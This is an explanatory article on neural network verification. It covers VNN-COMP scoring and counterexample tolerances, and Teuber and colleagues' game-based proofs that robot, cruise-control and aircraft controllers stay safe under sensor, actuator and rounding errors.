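| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 740 |

With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place. Accepting more counterexamples makes tools lose credit for proofs because of how the contest settles disagreements. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if one tool answers unsat and another submits a valid counterexample, they side with the counterexample. Once near misses count as valid, a near miss from one tool is enough for the organisers to mark wrong any tool that proved the property. That tool loses the points for its proof and incurs the 150-point penalty.

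The published counts fit this explanation exactly. NNV lost credit for 19 proofs, and its incorrect results rose from 0 to 19. SobolBox lost credit for 382, and its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. The number of violations credited to each tool didn't change.

A tool can lose credit in this way for a correct proof. Suppose the single neuron's output must stay below 0.964028, about 0.0000004 above its true maximum. A proof of this bound would be correct, but the 10⁻⁶ rule would count the input x = 2 as a violation.

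α,β-CROWN gained points although none of its own results changed. The contest scores each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so penalties for its rivals raised its relative score. Its 1600 is the maximum for 16 benchmarks.

SobolBox's figures need more caution. It samples inputs, searches locally for the most extreme outputs and answers unsat if it finds no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The contest credited them when nobody produced a valid counterexample, so neither 1,122 nor 740 is a count of proofs. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like tools to supply a proof with every unsat answer.

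Earlier contests settled disagreements in the same way. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer and a new standard format for counterexamples. By 2024 the penalty was 150 points. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) adds that some tools omitted outputs or reported ones that disagreed with the reference software. The organisers ignored all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

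Ladner and colleagues say that earlier contests allowed a fixed tolerance, but the rules sections for 2022 and 2024 don't mention one. Whether a tolerance was allowed matters when comparing tools between years, because a tolerance of one millionth changed the ranking in 2025.

The 2026 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times larger, but it causes less harm because near misses no longer count against tools that answered unsat. The organisers ran every check on a CPU. If a car uses a different chip, its engineers need to rerun the counterexample on that chip, and an unsat answer needs enough margin to cover the chip's rounding errors.

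### A robot with no room for error

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend proofs about real-valued controllers to the hardware that runs them. Their simplest example is a robot at a distance p from a wall. It can drive towards the wall or stand still, and it chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The rule is to choose any v of at least zero that satisfies

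p − Tv ≥ 0.

The robot then never travels further than the remaining distance to the wall before it chooses again. In exact arithmetic, this proves that it never hits the wall, however long it runs.

At the wall, the rule allows only zero velocity. If the wheels turn at one millimetre per second instead, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the small errors add up and the robot can't reverse. The rule is therefore unsafe for every positive bound on the velocity error, even though the proof about the exact model is correct.

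Letting the robot reverse fixes this. If δ is the largest possible velocity error, the robot may choose any v that satisfies p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. At the wall, it must then reverse at a speed of at least δ, so an error of at most δ cannot push it into the wall.

### The controller against the errors

To find out whether a set of control rules can tolerate errors, Teuber and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. Demon, who is the good player despite the name, makes the controller's choices. Angel chooses the errors and whatever is uncertain in the environment. Each round has four steps:

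1. Angel may change the sensor reading, up to a fixed bound.
2. Demon chooses an action that the rules allow.
3. Angel may change that action, again up to a fixed bound.
4. The physical system moves until the next round.

The rules are robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe for any number of rounds. An ordinary safety proof requires every permitted action to be safe when carried out exactly. Robustness requires only that each state have one action that remains safe under every permitted error.

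Demon loses if the robot can't reverse. If the robot can reverse and there is one wall, Demon wins for any velocity error δ up to half the top speed. If there is a second wall at distance W from the first, Demon wins only if δT is also at most W/2, because the error can move the robot by δT in either direction during the time T before the next choice.

Teuber and colleagues reduce the question to a formula in real arithmetic that a program can decide. The rules are robust if the formula is true, but they may also be robust if it is false, because the formula can include states the system never reaches from its permitted starting states. The cart that must stay between −2 and 2 had the same problem, since its invariant included starting positions at the edge of that range.

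A trained network can be unsafe even when the rules are robust. It outputs one action in each situation, and a separate check must show that this action is safe under every permitted error. No network can pass this check if the rules aren't robust, so an engineer can test the rules first to learn whether the network might be the cause of a failed proof.

For the robot, Teuber and colleagues use a simple formula as the controller instead of a trained network:

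v = M − 100/(p + 10),

with T = 1 and p between 0 and 100. With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, so the exact proof succeeds but leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, it reverses at a speed of 0.5 when it is at the wall. They prove that this second version stays safe when the distance reading and the velocity can each be wrong by up to 0.25.

It only just succeeds. In the worst case, the robot is at the wall but its sensor reads 0.25. The controller sets a velocity of about −0.256 and the velocity error adds 0.25, so the robot still reverses at about 0.006.

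### From an error bound to a chip

Teuber and colleagues use the velocity bound to decide how precisely the chip must calculate. The chip uses fixed-point numbers, which are stored as whole numbers with an implied binary point. A program called Daisy chooses how many bits to give each number and computes a guaranteed limit on the total rounding error.

With 32 bits for every number, the robot controller's rounding error is at most 0.00000537 and each calculation takes 68 clock cycles. The proof allows a velocity error of 0.25, so this is far more precise than necessary. Daisy found a version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 cycles, so knowing the size of the safety margin can also make the controller faster.

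But the 0.25 must cover all velocity error, from the wheels as well as from rounding. An engineer who expects the wheels to be off by up to 0.2 should therefore give Daisy a limit of 0.05.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues' more realistic examples start from existing proofs. In one, a neural network controls a car's acceleration relative to the car ahead and must avoid a collision without falling too far behind. Earlier work had proved the network safe in exact arithmetic, but they found that the control rules behind that proof were not robust.

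The rules allow the car to approach as long as braking at the maximum rate would still avoid a crash. In the most extreme permitted state, even slightly weaker braking causes a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the rules to leave a safety margin and proved the new rules safe and robust. They then showed that the existing network follows them even if its acceleration output is wrong by up to 1.0.

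A second cruise controller scores three actions (maximum braking, no relative acceleration and maximum acceleration) and picks the one with the highest score. When two scores are almost equal, even a tiny error can change the choice, so no error bound can guarantee that the deployed network always chooses the same action as the real-valued model. The proof therefore has to show that whenever an error could change the choice, the alternative is also safe. It shows this for errors of up to 0.01 in the scores.

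The last example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises pilots in an emergency. Teuber and colleagues verified two of its networks, which take over when the current advice is "do not climb" or "do not descend". The original control rules were robust enough here, though only to a limited degree. But earlier work had found the full set of networks unsafe, so these proofs don't show that the whole system is safe.

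| Controller | Proof time, exact model | Proof time, with errors | Bits per number | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 42 | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 656 |

The bits column shows how many bits are needed if every number has the same length. Varying the length saved only 2 to 6 percent of the bits and hardly changed the speed, unlike for the simple robot. Daisy took 1.5 to 2 hours per network to generate the code.

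Teuber and colleagues say that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead. This is fair for the second controller, but the first proof took more than four times as long as it did without errors. Still, nine minutes is a short time for a proof that covers imperfect brakes. The networks are small, the largest with about 12,000 parameters, but the proofs cover all the states in the model, which is usually harder than checking small changes around one input.

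The result also depends on nnenum, the VNN-COMP verifier used for the network proofs. The verifier had no incorrect results in 2025, but in 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 58 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. This is a good reason to confirm the four proofs with another verifier, though it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

### Putting the errors into the property

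The robot shows why the solver's delta can't stand in for errors in the real world. Let a be the error in the distance reading and b the error in the velocity, and let f be the controller. The unsafe formula should state that some p from 0 to 100, with a and b each between −0.25 and 0.25, satisfies

p − (f(p + a) + b) < 0.

Each error has a name, a unit and a limit that an engineer can test against the real machine. Each also appears where it occurs in the robot. The variable a affects what the controller reads, and b affects what the wheels do. If rounding has its own limit, it can be a third variable. An unsat answer then covers every combination of these errors.

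Delta still has to be chosen separately. With M = 9.5, the left side of the inequality is always at least about 0.006, so a delta of 0.001 is small enough to guarantee an unsat answer when the formula is a single constraint. The physical errors in the same formula are 250 times larger than that delta.

Suppose an engineer instead leaves out a and b and sets delta to 0.25. With M = 9.5, the exact robot is at least 0.5 from the wall after each step, so the solver must return unsat. With M = 10, the exact robot never passes the wall either, so unsat is also correct. But the robot with M = 10 eventually hits the wall if its wheels run too fast by any constant amount, however small.
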